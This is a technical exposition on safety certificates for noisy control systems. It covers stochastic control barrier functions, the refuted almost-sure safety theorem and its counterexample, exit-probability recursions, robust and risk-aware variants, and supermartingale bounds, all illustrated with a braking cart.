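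If the noise is unbounded, assuming a bound on it cannot guarantee safety forever, however large that bound is. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) points out that in discrete-time systems, unbounded noise takes the state out of the safe set in finite time with probability one. This holds in general only if the set is bounded, because a machine that can keep retreating from the danger may stay safe forever. In a bounded set, unbounded noise added at every step has at least some fixed positive probability of pushing the state out each time, so the state eventually leaves.

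### Noise in continuous time

The standard model of continuous-time noise is *Brownian motion*, written $W_t$, a continuous random path that starts at zero. Its changes over separate intervals are independent, and its change over $t$ seconds is normally distributed with mean zero and variance $t$. A typical change over $t$ seconds therefore has size $\sqrt t$, which is 1 for one second and 0.1 for a hundredth of a second.

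Suppose this noise acts on the cart's speed with strength 0.4:

$$dp = -v\,dt, \qquad dv = u\,dt + 0.4\,dW.$$

This is a *stochastic differential equation*. The terms with $dt$ are the *drift*, the average tendency, and the term with $dW$ is the noise. Over a second, the noise typically changes the speed by 0.4 m/s. Over a hundredth of a second, the typical change is 0.04 m/s, an average acceleration of 4 m/s², which is twice what the brakes can deliver. Over a ten-thousandth of a second, the average acceleration is 40 m/s². Over a short enough interval, it typically exceeds any fixed bound, so there is no sensible level at which to cut off the disturbance.

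The chain rule changes as well. Suppose the cart's speed is equally likely to be 4.4 or 3.6 m/s instead of 4. The stopping distance is then 4.84 or 3.24 metres, which averages 4.04 metres, not 4. An error upwards costs more than an equal error downwards saves, because the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. With ordinary smooth motion, such second-order effects vanish over short intervals. With Brownian motion they don't, because the squared change over a short interval averages exactly the length of the interval. *Itô's formula* adds them to the drift. If $\dot x = f + gu$ has noise $\sigma\,dW$ added to it, then

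$$dh = m\,dt + s\,dW, \qquad m = \nabla h \cdot (f + gu) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\sigma^\top \nabla^2 h\,\sigma\big), \qquad s = \nabla h \cdot \sigma.$$

Here $\nabla^2 h$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how $h$ curves, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix.

For $h = p - v^2/4$, the second derivative in $v$ is $-\tfrac12$, so the correction is $\tfrac12 \cdot 0.4^2 \cdot (-\tfrac12) = -0.04$. Full braking at 4 m/s would keep $h$ exactly constant without noise, but with noise $h$ has a drift of $-0.04$ and a noise term of size 0.8.

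The noise is a bigger problem than the small negative drift. Over a hundredth of a second, the drift lowers $h$ by 0.4 millimetres, while the noise moves it by about 8 centimetres in one direction or the other. Even under full braking, a cart that starts on the boundary will almost immediately leave the set that the certificate was supposed to keep it in. It will not necessarily crash, since later noise may slow it down.

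### A theorem and its counterexample

The obvious repair is to replace the rate of change in the CBF inequality with the drift $m$, including Itô's correction. Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, did this. For a rate of 1, the condition is that at every state with $h > 0$ some command achieves

$$m \ge -h.$$

Clark's theorem, published in *Automatica* in 2021, stated that a controller satisfying this condition keeps the system in the safe set for all time with probability one. That was far stronger than the usual results for random systems, which cover a limited time or allow some probability of failure. The condition is also linear in the command, so a quadratic program can enforce it. In Clark's simulation, several agents avoided collisions and still reached their destinations.

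Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, noticed that the theorem contradicted another published result, under which the state can leave the set with positive probability. They considered a single state that must stay above a fixed level, with constant noise and an untrusted controller that always drives it down. At the boundary, a filter that enforces Clark's condition cancels this downward command, leaving only noise, which drives the state out of the set. They concluded that the condition ensures safety only "in probability".

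So, Clark and Fan (2023), one of whom had stated the original theorem, refuted it in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold*. Their counterexample has no control input. The state is Brownian motion, $dx = dW$, the safe set is $x \ge 0$, and $h(x) = x$. The drift of $h$ is zero, which is at least $-h$ wherever $h$ is positive, so the theorem's condition holds. The theorem therefore implies that the path never becomes negative. But $W_t$ is normally distributed around zero, so it is negative with probability 1/2 at any time $t > 0$.

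The failure is just as plain from a start well inside the set. If $x$ starts at 1, the *reflection principle* gives the chance that it has reached zero by time $T$. Once a path touches zero, it is equally likely to end up above or below by symmetry. Half of the paths that have touched zero by time $T$ are therefore below it at that time, and no path can get below zero without touching it. So

$$\Pr(\text{exit by } T) = 2\,\Pr(x_T < 0) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\right),$$

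where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. This gives 0.32 by time 1 and 0.92 by time 100, and it tends to 1. The theorem claimed zero for all of these.

Clark's condition controls only the average. In the deterministic case, the CBF inequality keeps $e^{t}h$ from decreasing, so the single trajectory stays safe if it starts safe. With noise, the condition only keeps the expected value of $e^{t}h$ from decreasing. In the Brownian example, the average of $x$ stays at 1 forever because the paths that climb to large values offset those that have gone below zero. Safety concerns each path separately, so a large margin on one run does not make up for a crash on another.

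### The gap in the proof

Clark's proof compares $h$ with a simpler process $U$, which starts at a fixed low level $\theta$ no higher than the starting value of $h$. $U$ changes only while $h$ is below $\theta$, when it receives the same noise as $h$ and also drifts downward at rate $\theta$.

If $U$ never exceeded $h$, the theorem would follow. $U$ is a *supermartingale*, a random process whose expected next value, given the past, is no larger than its present value. A standard inequality for such processes bounds the chance that $U$ drops below $-\epsilon$ before time $t$ by $\theta t/\epsilon$. If $U$ never exceeded $h$, the same bound would apply to $h$, and since $\theta$ can be arbitrarily small, the chance of $h$ dropping below $-\epsilon$ would be zero.

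The proof that $U$ stays at or below $h$ uses induction on the times at which $h$ crosses $\theta$. If the claim holds up to one crossing, it holds up to the next. This covers all time only if the crossing times grow without bound. Once a Brownian path reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often in any interval starting at that moment, however short. So and colleagues show that in their example, with probability one, all the crossing times in the induction fall at a single finite instant, so the induction never gets past that instant, even after infinitely many steps.

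The step-by-step comparison leaves out *local time*, which measures how much a path lingers at a level. Here it grows whenever $h$ is at $\theta$. In the Brownian example, *Tanaka's formula*, a version of Itô's formula for functions with a kink, shows that $U$ equals the smaller of $h$ and $\theta$, plus half the local time, minus the steady fall. The local time can raise $U$ above $h$, and then a lower bound on $U$ does not give one on $h$.

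So and colleagues cite five later papers that relied on the guarantee. The proofs of Clark's extensions to certificates of higher relative degree and to noisy sensors also use the theorem.

### Barriers that grow to infinity

Clark's paper also contains a version for *reciprocal* barriers, the older kind such as $B = 1/h$. This version requires the drift of $B$ to be at most $\alpha_3(h)$, where $\alpha_3$ is a class-K function. The original proof used the same kind of induction, but the guarantee still holds, since So and colleagues proved it another way, using Tanaka's formula.

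The idea is clearest when the drift of $B$ never exceeds a constant $c$. The expected value of $B$ is then at most $B_0 + ct$ after $t$ seconds, where $B_0$ is its starting value. A positive quantity with a small average is rarely large, and the corresponding inequality for whole paths gives

$$\Pr\big(B \text{ reaches } K \text{ before time } t\big) \le \frac{B_0 + ct}{K}.$$

To leave the set, a continuous path must pass through $h = 0$, where $B$ is infinite. $B$ would have to reach every level $K$ on the way, and the bound goes to zero as $K$ grows. In contrast, $h$ only has to fall by a finite amount for the path to leave, so a bound on its average cannot rule out an exit.

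Itô's formula turns the condition on $B$ into one on $h$. Since $1/h$ curves upwards, noise raises it on average, and the drift of $B$ is $-m/h^2 + s^2/h^3$. Multiplying by $h^2$ gives the corrected condition of So and colleagues:

$$m - \frac{s^2}{h} \;\ge\; -h^2\,\alpha_3(h).$$

The term $s^2/h$ is what the refuted condition lacked. Nishimura and Hoshino had already derived a more permissive condition of this kind, in which the drift of $B$ may grow in proportion to $B$:

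$$m - \frac{s^2}{h} \;\ge\; -\gamma h.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this differs from Clark's condition only by the new term. For the cart at 4 m/s, where $s^2 = 0.64$, the two conditions require the following braking:

| Margin $h$ | Refuted condition | With the term $s^2/h$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.02 m/s² | 1.18 m/s² |
| 1 m | 1.52 m/s² | 1.84 m/s² |
| 50 cm | 1.77 m/s² | 2.41 m/s² |
| 10 cm | 1.97 m/s² | 5.17 m/s² |
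| 1 cm | 2.02 m/s² | 34 m/s² |

The brakes can provide only 2 m/s² of deceleration, so no allowed command satisfies the valid condition when the margin is below about 82 centimetres. The refuted condition looks almost achievable up to the boundary, which helps explain its appeal.

The need for unlimited control comes from the noise. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with $\dot x = x + u$ and the requirement $x < 1$. Without noise, the reciprocal condition requires a command that approaches $-1$ at the boundary, but with noise of constant intensity, the required command goes to minus infinity.

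They then simulated a car that wants to drive at 22 m/s behind a slower one, with noise in its speed and in the gap. They compared a reciprocal barrier with a milder condition, $m \ge 0$, which stops $h$ from falling on average. Each case had 20 runs:

| | Reciprocal barrier | Milder condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited control | 90% safe | 70% safe |
| Braking limited to half the acceleration of gravity | 25% safe | 65% safe |

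The difference between 70% and 65% is a single run, but the drop from 18 safe runs to 5 is probably not due to chance. It probably happened because the reciprocal condition is lenient at large margins and then requires harder braking near the boundary than the limited brakes can deliver. Even with unlimited control, the reciprocal barrier failed twice. The theorem allows no failures, but it assumes a controller that reacts continuously, whereas the simulation moved in steps of half a millisecond.

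Noise that fades at the boundary is an exception. If $dh = -h\,dt + 0.5\,h\,dW$, the noise shrinks in proportion to the margin $h$, which stays positive forever with no increase in control. This system satisfies Nishimura and Hoshino's condition with $\gamma = 1.25$ but not the stricter one of So and colleagues, who observe that a set can generally be invariant under noise only if the noise vanishes at its boundary or the control becomes infinite there. A gust does not weaken as the cart nears the boundary, so the cart would need infinite braking there.

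### How fast the control must grow

Unlimited control is not enough by itself. So and colleagues show that the outcome depends on how fast the drift grows compared with the noise as $h$ approaches zero. Suppose

$$\frac{m}{s^2} = \frac{c}{h^{q}}$$

with positive constants $c$ and $q$. If $q$ is below 1 and the noise does not fade, $h$ reaches zero in finite time with positive probability, even though the drift away from the boundary becomes infinite there. With $s = 1$ and $m = 1/\sqrt h$, for example, the drift is 10 at a margin of 0.01 and 100 at a margin of 0.0001, and some paths still get through. If $q$ is above 1, $h$ never reaches zero. At the critical rate, $q = 1$, it never reaches zero if $c$ is at least $\tfrac12$.

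A rough calculation explains why $q = 1$ is the dividing line. From a margin $h$, noise of strength $s$ typically needs about $h^2/s^2$ seconds to reach the boundary. In that time, the drift pushes the state back by about

$$\frac{c\,s^2}{h^{q}} \cdot \frac{h^2}{s^2} = c\,h^{1-q} \cdot h.$$

Near the boundary, this becomes a negligible fraction of $h$ if $q < 1$, so the drift acts too late. If $q > 1$, it becomes many times $h$. If $q = 1$, it is the same fraction of $h$ at every distance from the boundary, and the outcome depends on the constant $c$.

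The threshold of $\tfrac12$ also appears in the geometry of Brownian motion. The distance of an $n$-dimensional Brownian motion from the origin has noise of strength 1 and a drift equal to the constant $(n-1)/2$ divided by the distance. In the plane this constant is exactly $\tfrac12$, and a path that starts away from the origin never hits it, whereas on a line the constant is zero and the path does hit the origin. The reciprocal condition with $B = 1/h$ requires a constant of about 1 near the boundary, as in three dimensions. The required drift therefore grows at the right rate near the boundary, but its constant is twice as large as necessary.

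A machine with limited actuators has no growing drift. As the cart nears its boundary at 4 m/s, $m$ is at most $-0.04$, however close it gets, while $s$ stays at 0.8. Nishimura and Hoshino nevertheless give a bound for limited control that is meant to hold for all time. In one of their examples, the state must stay above 1, the noise has strength 0.1, the control can push up or down at a speed of at most 1, and the stated probability of staying safe is at least 0.862. However, their argument covers only one approach to the boundary. The filter lets the state fall back each time the control has pushed it away, so the state approaches the boundary repeatedly. Each approach has some chance of crossing, so the state eventually leaves the safe region. None of their ten simulated paths left, but the simulation lasted only a limited time.

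Reciprocal barriers remain in use, as in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026), while *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a refined form of the condition on $h$. For machines with limited actuators and persistent noise, researchers more often ask how likely the system is to leave the safe set within a fixed time. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) does this for a noisy state that must stay positive for 150 steps, and *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) addresses whether the exit probability stays below a chosen threshold under Brownian noise.

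## Computing the probability of staying safe

The *exit probability* is the probability that the system leaves a set at least once within a stated time. Here the set is the allowed region $A$, which contains every state outside the failure set. Over $N$ steps,

$$\text{exit probability} = 1 - \Pr\big(x_k \in A \ \text{for all } k = 0, \dots, N\big).$$

The probability that a system leaves its safe set within $N$ time steps depends on the starting state, the controller and $N$. For systems with few state variables, a computer can approximate the lowest exit probability that any controller can achieve.

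### Ten steps on an interval

Suppose the next state is $x_{k+1} = u_k + d_k$, where the control can take any value, $d_k$ is a fresh standard normal number at each step, and the state must stay between $-1$ and $1$. The state survives a step if $d$ lands between $-1-u$ and $1-u$. This window always has width 2, and it captures the most probability when it is centred on the peak of the bell curve. The best control is therefore $u = 0$, which gives a survival probability of 0.683 per step from anywhere in the interval. Over ten steps, this becomes

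$$0.683^{10} \approx 2.2\%.$$

With $u = 0.5$ at every step, the probability is 0.9%. For any command, some value of $d$ drives the state out, so the worst-case safe set is empty and doesn't distinguish the two controllers.

Extending the horizon to infinity doesn't distinguish them either, because both survival probabilities fall to zero. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) states that this happens under any unbounded additive noise, but a system that can keep moving away from the unsafe region is an exception. Suppose $dx = u\,dt + dW$ with $u$ between $-1$ and $1$, and $x$ must stay positive. Starting from $x = 1$, keeping $u = 1$ makes $x$ stay positive forever with probability $1 - e^{-2}$, or about 86%, although noise could still drive $x$ to zero from any safe state.

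### The recursion

Let $P_k(x)$ be the greatest achievable probability of staying in $A$ from step $k$ to step $N$, starting from state $x$. At the last step, $P_N$ is 1 inside $A$ and 0 outside. Earlier values follow by working backwards:

$$P_k(x) = \mathbf{1}_A(x)\, \max_u\, \mathbb{E}\big[P_{k+1}(f(x,u,d))\big].$$

The factor $\mathbf{1}_A(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is in $A$ and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the noise. In the interval example, $P_9$ is 0.683 throughout the interval, $P_8$ is 0.466, and $P_0$ is 0.022.

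Abate, Prandini, Lygeros and Sastry published this method in 2008, and Summers and Lygeros extended it in 2010 to reaching a target while avoiding failure. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove, under continuity assumptions, that no controller can do better, even one that remembers the past or randomises its commands.

The recursion replaces the Hamilton-Jacobi minimum over disturbances with an average, and the margin $\ell$ with a score of 1 for safe states and 0 for unsafe ones. A trajectory's score is the lowest score along it, which is 1 only if every state is safe, so the expected score is the probability of staying safe.

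A margin in metres would not work here. Suppose the present margin is 1 metre and the worst future margin is equally likely to be 0 or 2 metres. The smallest margin overall is then 0 or 1 metre, which averages 0.5. But a recursion that first averages the future margin, then takes the smaller of that average and the present margin, gives 1.

### A safe set for every probability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability divides the states into safe and unsafe. The recursion instead gives each state a probability of staying safe, so the designer has to choose a threshold. The states with $P_0 \ge 0.99$ form one set, and those with $P_0 \ge 0.999$ form a smaller set inside it.

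If the cart receives an independent random push every tenth of a second, normally distributed with standard deviation 1/6 m/s², full braking is the best response. From 4 m/s, it stops the cart in about two seconds, or 20 pushes. An early push changes the stopping distance more than a late one, because extra speed $e$ at speed $v$ adds about $ve/2$ metres. The stopping distance averages 4 metres, and adding the variances of these effects gives a standard deviation of 8.6 centimetres.

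| Probability of stopping before the wall | Gap needed at 4 m/s |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.00 m |
| 90% | 4.11 m |
| 99% | 4.21 m |
| 99.9% | 4.28 m |
| 99.9999% | 4.43 m |

A longer horizon hardly changes these figures, because the cart can back away once it has stopped. The worst-case calculation, which covers every push of up to three standard deviations, gave 5.33 metres. It assumes that every push is as large as possible and directed at the wall, whereas independent pushes mostly cancel out.

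Unlike with a worst-case safe set, a machine can leave the 99% set even under the best control. Under that control, the probability of staying safe stays the same on average from one step to the next, but it rises and falls on individual runs. For a cart at 4.21 metres, a first push of one standard deviation towards the wall raises the chance of a crash from 1% to about 1.8%, while an equal push away from the wall lowers it to about 0.2%.

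If a safety filter checks only whether the current state is in the 99% set, the controller can keep driving the cart back to the edge of that set, and each approach carries a new 1% risk. After 100 independent approaches, the chance of at least one crash is 63%.

### The equation in continuous time

For motion with Brownian noise, $dx = f(x,u)\,dt + \sigma\,dW$, shrinking the time step turns the recursion into the *second-order Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation*:

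$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial t} + \max_u\Big\{\nabla P \cdot f(x,u) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\sigma^\top \nabla^2 P\,\sigma\big)\Big\} = 0.$$

At the final time $T$, $P$ is 1 inside the allowed region. Before then, it is 0 where the noise immediately carries the state out. The equation for $P$ is called a Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, after Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming. The name leaves out Isaacs because the equation has no opponent, and so no minimum over $d$. It has a diffusion term instead, which contains second derivatives and comes from Itô's formula.

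For the Brownian path that must stay above zero, the reflection principle gives the solution,

$$P(x,t) = 1 - 2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{x}{\sqrt{T-t}}\right).$$

At time $T$, this function jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary. At any earlier time it rises smoothly, because noise can still push a safe state across the boundary before $T$. One second before $T$, it is 0.38 at $x = 0.5$ and 0.95 at $x = 2$.

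*The Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problem and Set Characterization for Diffusions* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Chatterjee and Lygeros, 2012) derives the equation for reaching a target with at least a given probability while avoiding an obstacle. Staying safe is the special case in which the target at the deadline is everything outside the failure set. The classical theory does not apply because of the jump at the final time, so the paper uses viscosity solutions that may be discontinuous.

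They also assume that noise acts directly on every state variable. The cart violates this assumption because noise affects its gap only through its speed. As a result, $P$ is not zero everywhere on the boundary. A cart that touches the wall while moving away from it is almost certainly safe.

If the controller is fixed, the maximum disappears and the equation becomes linear. *Safe Control in the Presence of Stochastic Uncertainties* (Chern, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses such equations to calculate the exact distributions of the smallest value of $h$ during an interval, the first exit time and the time to return to the safe set. The method also gives the actual exit probability for filters that enforce the drift condition from Clark's refuted theorem, which would be zero if the theorem were true.

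### What the computation costs

Laurenti and Lahijanian call exact computation of the recursion infeasible because it requires solving an optimisation problem at each of infinitely many states. A grid makes the number of states finite, but that number grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The discrete-time recursion also requires more computation at each grid point, because it averages over every state that the noise could lead to.

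In *Underapproximation of Reach-Avoid Sets for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems via Lagrangian Methods* (2017), Gleason, Vinod and Oishi timed the recursion on the cart's equations with noise in both variables. A grid of 41 by 41 points took 8 seconds, and one of 82 by 82 took 60 seconds. They did not attempt a comparison for a spacecraft docking problem with four state variables because the recursion required too much computation.

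A probability computed on a grid is also only an approximation, and it may be too high. The 2021 survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, by Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, describes *finite abstractions*, which replace the system with a simpler one that has finitely many states and a known error. One type divides the region into cells and bounds the probability of moving from any point in one cell to each of the others. Running the recursion with the least favourable probabilities within those bounds gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of staying safe. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that this lower bound approaches the true optimum as the cells shrink, though the method takes the same exponential amount of computation as the grid.

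### When the noise model is wrong

The recursion also requires the full distribution of the noise, and the figures for the cart depend heavily on the assumption that pushes are independent. Suppose the push comes from a slope, so that it varies from trip to trip with the same standard deviation of 1/6 m/s² but stays constant during each stop. The pushes then no longer cancel, and a cart that brakes at 4.21 metres crashes on 27% of trips instead of 1%. It would have to brake at 4.96 metres for a 99% chance of stopping in time.

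*Distributionally robust* reachability protects against errors of this kind. Yang (2017), in *A Dynamic Game Approach to Distributionally Robust Safety Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, assumes only that the noise distribution $\mu$ belongs to a known *ambiguity set* $\mathcal{D}$. This set might contain all distributions on a given range whose mean and variance are close to the measured ones. The recursion becomes

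$$P_k(x) = \mathbf{1}_A(x)\, \max_u\, \min_{\mu \in \mathcal{D}}\, \mathbb{E}_{d \sim \mu}\big[P_{k+1}(f(x,u,d))\big].$$

The opponent now chooses a distribution from $\mathcal{D}$ instead of a disturbance. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains a single distribution, this is the ordinary recursion. If it contains every distribution on a bounded set, the opponent can put all the probability on the worst disturbance, and the problem becomes the worst-case one. This formulation covers a steady slope if $\mathcal{D}$ allows a large enough shift in the mean, since the opponent can choose the same shift at every step.

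Yang tested the method on a simulated thermostat that had to keep a temperature between 19 and 22 °C for 90 minutes, with a target probability of 95%. The designer assumed bell-shaped noise with half the true variance. The ordinary controller failed in 1,365 of 10,000 runs, so it was safe only 86% of the time. The robust one failed in 5 runs. (The paper gives its safety probability as 0.995, but 5 failures in 10,000 make it 0.9995.)

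The robust method can give a much weaker guarantee. In the interval example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 1. If the noise is normal, the state stays in the interval for ten steps with probability 99.94%. If the designer knows only the noise's mean and variance, Chebyshev's inequality implies that the chance of leaving at each step could be as high as 1 in 16, and the guarantee for ten steps falls to 52%. Yang notes that the method's computation still grows exponentially with dimension, and each step now includes a search over distributions.

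### How bad the failures are

An exit probability does not measure how severe a failure is. A cart braking from 4.21 metres hits the wall 1% of the time, typically at about a third of a metre per second. A cart whose brakes work perfectly on 99% of trips and fail completely on the other 1% has the same exit probability, but it hits the wall at 4 metres per second.

*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) separates the two. For a random cost $Y$ and a fraction $\alpha$,

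$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Y) = \min_s \Big\{ s + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Y - s,\, 0)\big]\Big\}.$$

For a continuous distribution, this is the average cost in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, and the best $s$ is the cost at which those cases begin. *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues, 2021) takes $Y$ to be the largest violation along a trajectory and calls a state safe if some controller keeps the CVaR below a threshold $r$. For the cart that always has brakes, the modelled position goes an average of about 3 centimetres past the wall in the worst 1% of runs. For the cart whose brakes sometimes fail, it goes an average of nearly 8 metres past the wall in the worst 1% of three-second runs. With $\alpha = 1$ and a cost of 1 for any violation, the definition reduces to the ordinary exit probability.

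Minimising CVaR is harder than minimising a probability, because the best command can depend on the past. If the cart has already gone 3 centimetres past the wall, another violation of 2 centimetres adds nothing to the largest one. A controller that sees only the present state doesn't know this. The computer could track the largest violation so far as an extra state variable, but that makes the grid bigger. Chapman and colleagues instead prove an upper bound for any $\lambda \ge 1$:

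$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\Big(\max_k g(x_k)\Big) \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_k e^{\lambda g(x_k)}\Big),$$

where $g$ measures the violation at each step. The right-hand side contains an expected sum, which ordinary dynamic programming can minimise, and one computation serves every $\alpha$.

The bound can be loose. Chapman and colleagues present results for $\lambda = 14$ from a simulation in which a temperature had to stay within a one-degree range. At $\alpha = 0.01$, this bound is at least 0.33 degrees too high even without noise. In a second simulation, of two stormwater tanks, the sets from the bound contained 66% to 84% of the states that direct estimates classed as safe.

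### When the worst case will do

If a worst-case filter covers every disturbance up to a cut-off, the probability of a crash is at most the probability that some disturbance exceeds it. Gleason and colleagues start from the desired probability of staying safe, $\beta$, and choose a set that contains the disturbance at each of the $N$ steps with probability $\beta^{1/N}$. All $N$ disturbances then fall in the set with probability $\beta$, so every state in the worst-case safe set has a probability of at least $\beta$ of staying safe. For linear systems, their method uses geometric shapes instead of a grid. It took 1 second on the cart's equations and 14.5 seconds on the spacecraft's.

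The worst-case set is nearly as large as the true one when the noise is weak or the horizon is short. In tests by Gleason and colleagues, the gap widened as the horizon grew from one step to five. For the cart, a 99% guarantee over three seconds must cover pushes of up to 0.60 m/s², which requires 5.71 metres instead of 4.21 metres at 4 m/s.

With stronger noise, the substitute becomes too cautious to be useful. If the pushes have a standard deviation of 0.6 m/s², the same guarantee requires a bound of 2.15 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver. The worst-case method then accepts only carts at least 12.7 metres from the wall, too far to reach it in three seconds, although braking from about 4.8 metres would succeed 99% of the time.

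Chapman and colleagues consider worst-case methods appropriate when nobody has probabilistic information about the disturbance and the resulting controller is still useful in practice. The extra distance also protects against a wrong noise model. If the pushes with standard deviation 1/6 m/s² actually come from a slope that stays constant during each stop, a cart that brakes at 5.71 metres crashes on about 0.02% of trips, and one that brakes at 4.21 metres crashes on 27%.

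## Barrier bounds on the exit probability

The recursion computes the lowest exit probability from every state, which is more than an engineer usually needs. Certifying one starting state only requires showing that the exit probability from it is below an acceptable limit. A barrier function can provide this bound through a condition on a single step of the motion, much as a CBF certifies safety for motion without noise.

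### An average that cannot rise

Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas extended barrier certificates to random systems in the 2000s. Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2025), in *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, state their result for discrete time. The certificate is a function $B$ with

$$B \ge 0 \ \text{everywhere}, \qquad B \ge 1 \ \text{in the failure set}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[B(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k] \le B(x_k) \ \text{at all other states}.$$

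Unlike $h$, this $B$ is large near the failure set. By the theorem, the probability of ever reaching that set from $x_0$ is at most $B(x_0)$.

To prove it, we freeze the value of $B$ on each run at the first failure. The average of the frozen value over all runs still cannot rise, so after $k$ steps it is at most $B(x_0)$. The frozen value is at least 1 on runs that have failed by then and at least 0 on the others, so its average is at least the probability of failure by step $k$. This probability is therefore at most $B(x_0)$ for every $k$.

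The same argument works for any threshold. If $W_k$ is a supermartingale that never becomes negative, then

$$\Pr(W_k \text{ ever reaches } \lambda) \le \frac{W_0}{\lambda}.$$

This is *Ville's inequality*, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939.

The bound can be exact, as in the earlier example of a noisy state that must stay positive, with the control at full strength, so that $dx = dt + dW$. For $B = e^{-2x}$, the motion contributes $-2B$ to the drift and Itô's correction contributes $+2B$, so the average of $B$ stays constant. From $x = 1$ the bound is $e^{-2}$, which matches the exit probability given earlier. In general, the exit probability over unlimited time satisfies all three conditions, so it is the smallest possible barrier. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) mentions necessary and sufficient conditions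 that researchers obtained by relaxing the Bellman equations behind the recursion.

For a bounded safe set with persistent noise, however, the exit probability over unlimited time is 1, so no barrier can prove a smaller bound. *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) therefore bounds the probability of exit within a finite time.

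### Letting the average rise until a deadline

Suppose $B$ may rise by up to $c$ per step on average, and the guarantee has to last $N$ steps. Then $B(x_k) + c(N-k)$ is a supermartingale, because the second term shrinks by $c$ at every step. Ville's inequality gives

$$\Pr(\text{exit within } N \text{ steps}) \le B(x_0) + cN.$$

This bound soon exceeds 1 and becomes useless. Santoyo and colleagues allow the rise to depend on the state. In continuous time they require the drift of $B$ to be at most $\beta - \alpha B$, so that $B$ may rise where it is small but less so, or not at all, where it is large. If $\alpha \ge \beta > 0$, the bound for $T$ seconds becomes

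$$\Pr(\text{exit by } T) \le 1 - \big(1 - B(x_0)\big)\,e^{-\beta T}.$$

With $B(x_0) = 0.1$ and $\beta T = 1$, a constant allowance gives a bound of 1.1, whereas this one gives 0.67.

Santoyo and colleagues search for $B$ with sum-of-squares programming. Their first example is a noisy state that decays towards zero and must stay between $-1$ and $1$ for one second. At high noise levels, an older method with a constant allowance gave bounds of 1 or more, while a polynomial of degree 16 still gave useful bounds. In a second example, with two state variables, the bound without control was 86% at the lowest of four noise levels. They then searched for a controller as well as a barrier, and found a quadratic controller that met their target of 10%.

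### The bound for a CBF

A safety filter can enforce a similar condition on the margin $h$. In discrete time it chooses a command for which

$$\mathbb{E}[h(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k] \ge \alpha\,h(x_k), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

If $h$ never exceeds some number $M$, then

$$W_k = \alpha^{-N} M - \alpha^{-k} h(x_k)$$

is never negative during the $N$ steps. It is also a supermartingale, because the expected value of $\alpha^{-k}h$ cannot fall. When $h$ becomes negative, $W_k$ exceeds $\alpha^{-N}M$. Ville's inequality then gives

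$$\Pr(\text{exit within } N \text{ steps}) \le \frac{W_0}{\alpha^{-N}M} = 1 - \frac{\alpha^N h(x_0)}{M}.$$

If the filter instead lets the expected margin fall by $c$ per step, $h(x_0) - cN$ replaces $\alpha^N h(x_0)$.

Suppose $h$ is at most 10, starts at 5 and does not decrease in expectation. The bound on the exit probability is then 50%, regardless of the number of steps or the strength of the noise. A condition on the expected change alone cannot give a tighter bound, because it allows $h$ to jump on the first step to either 10 or just below zero with nearly equal probability, and such a system fails about half the time.

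The bound is also awkward to apply to ordinary margins, such as the distance to an obstacle, which have no upper limit. An engineer can cap $h$ at some $M$, but noise can then lower $h$ and not raise it past $M$, so the expected value declines near the cap.

### Using the variance and the largest drop

Most machines cannot lose their whole margin in one step. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, exploit this with an inequality that David Freedman published in 1975. It needs two more numbers: $\Delta$, the furthest that $h$ can land below its expected next value, and $\sigma$, an upper limit on the standard deviation of that next value. It does not need a cap on $h$. With

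$$\lambda = \frac{\alpha^N h(x_0)}{\Delta}, \qquad \nu = \frac{N\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

the bound is

$$\Pr(\text{exit within } N \text{ steps}) \le \left(\frac{\nu}{\lambda+\nu}\right)^{\lambda+\nu} e^{\lambda}.$$

The proof applies Ville's inequality to an exponential, which grows very large on the runs that lose a lot of margin. Take the case where the expected margin stays constant, and let $s$ be the fall in one step divided by $\Delta$. Then $s$ is at most 1 and averages zero. For any $\gamma > 0$ and any $s \le 1$,

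$$e^{\gamma s} \le 1 + \gamma s + (e^\gamma - 1 - \gamma)\,s^2.$$

Averaging removes the middle term, so $e^{\gamma s}$ has an average of at most $\exp\big((e^\gamma-1-\gamma)\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2\big)$. If $S_k$ is the total fall so far in units of $\Delta$, it follows that

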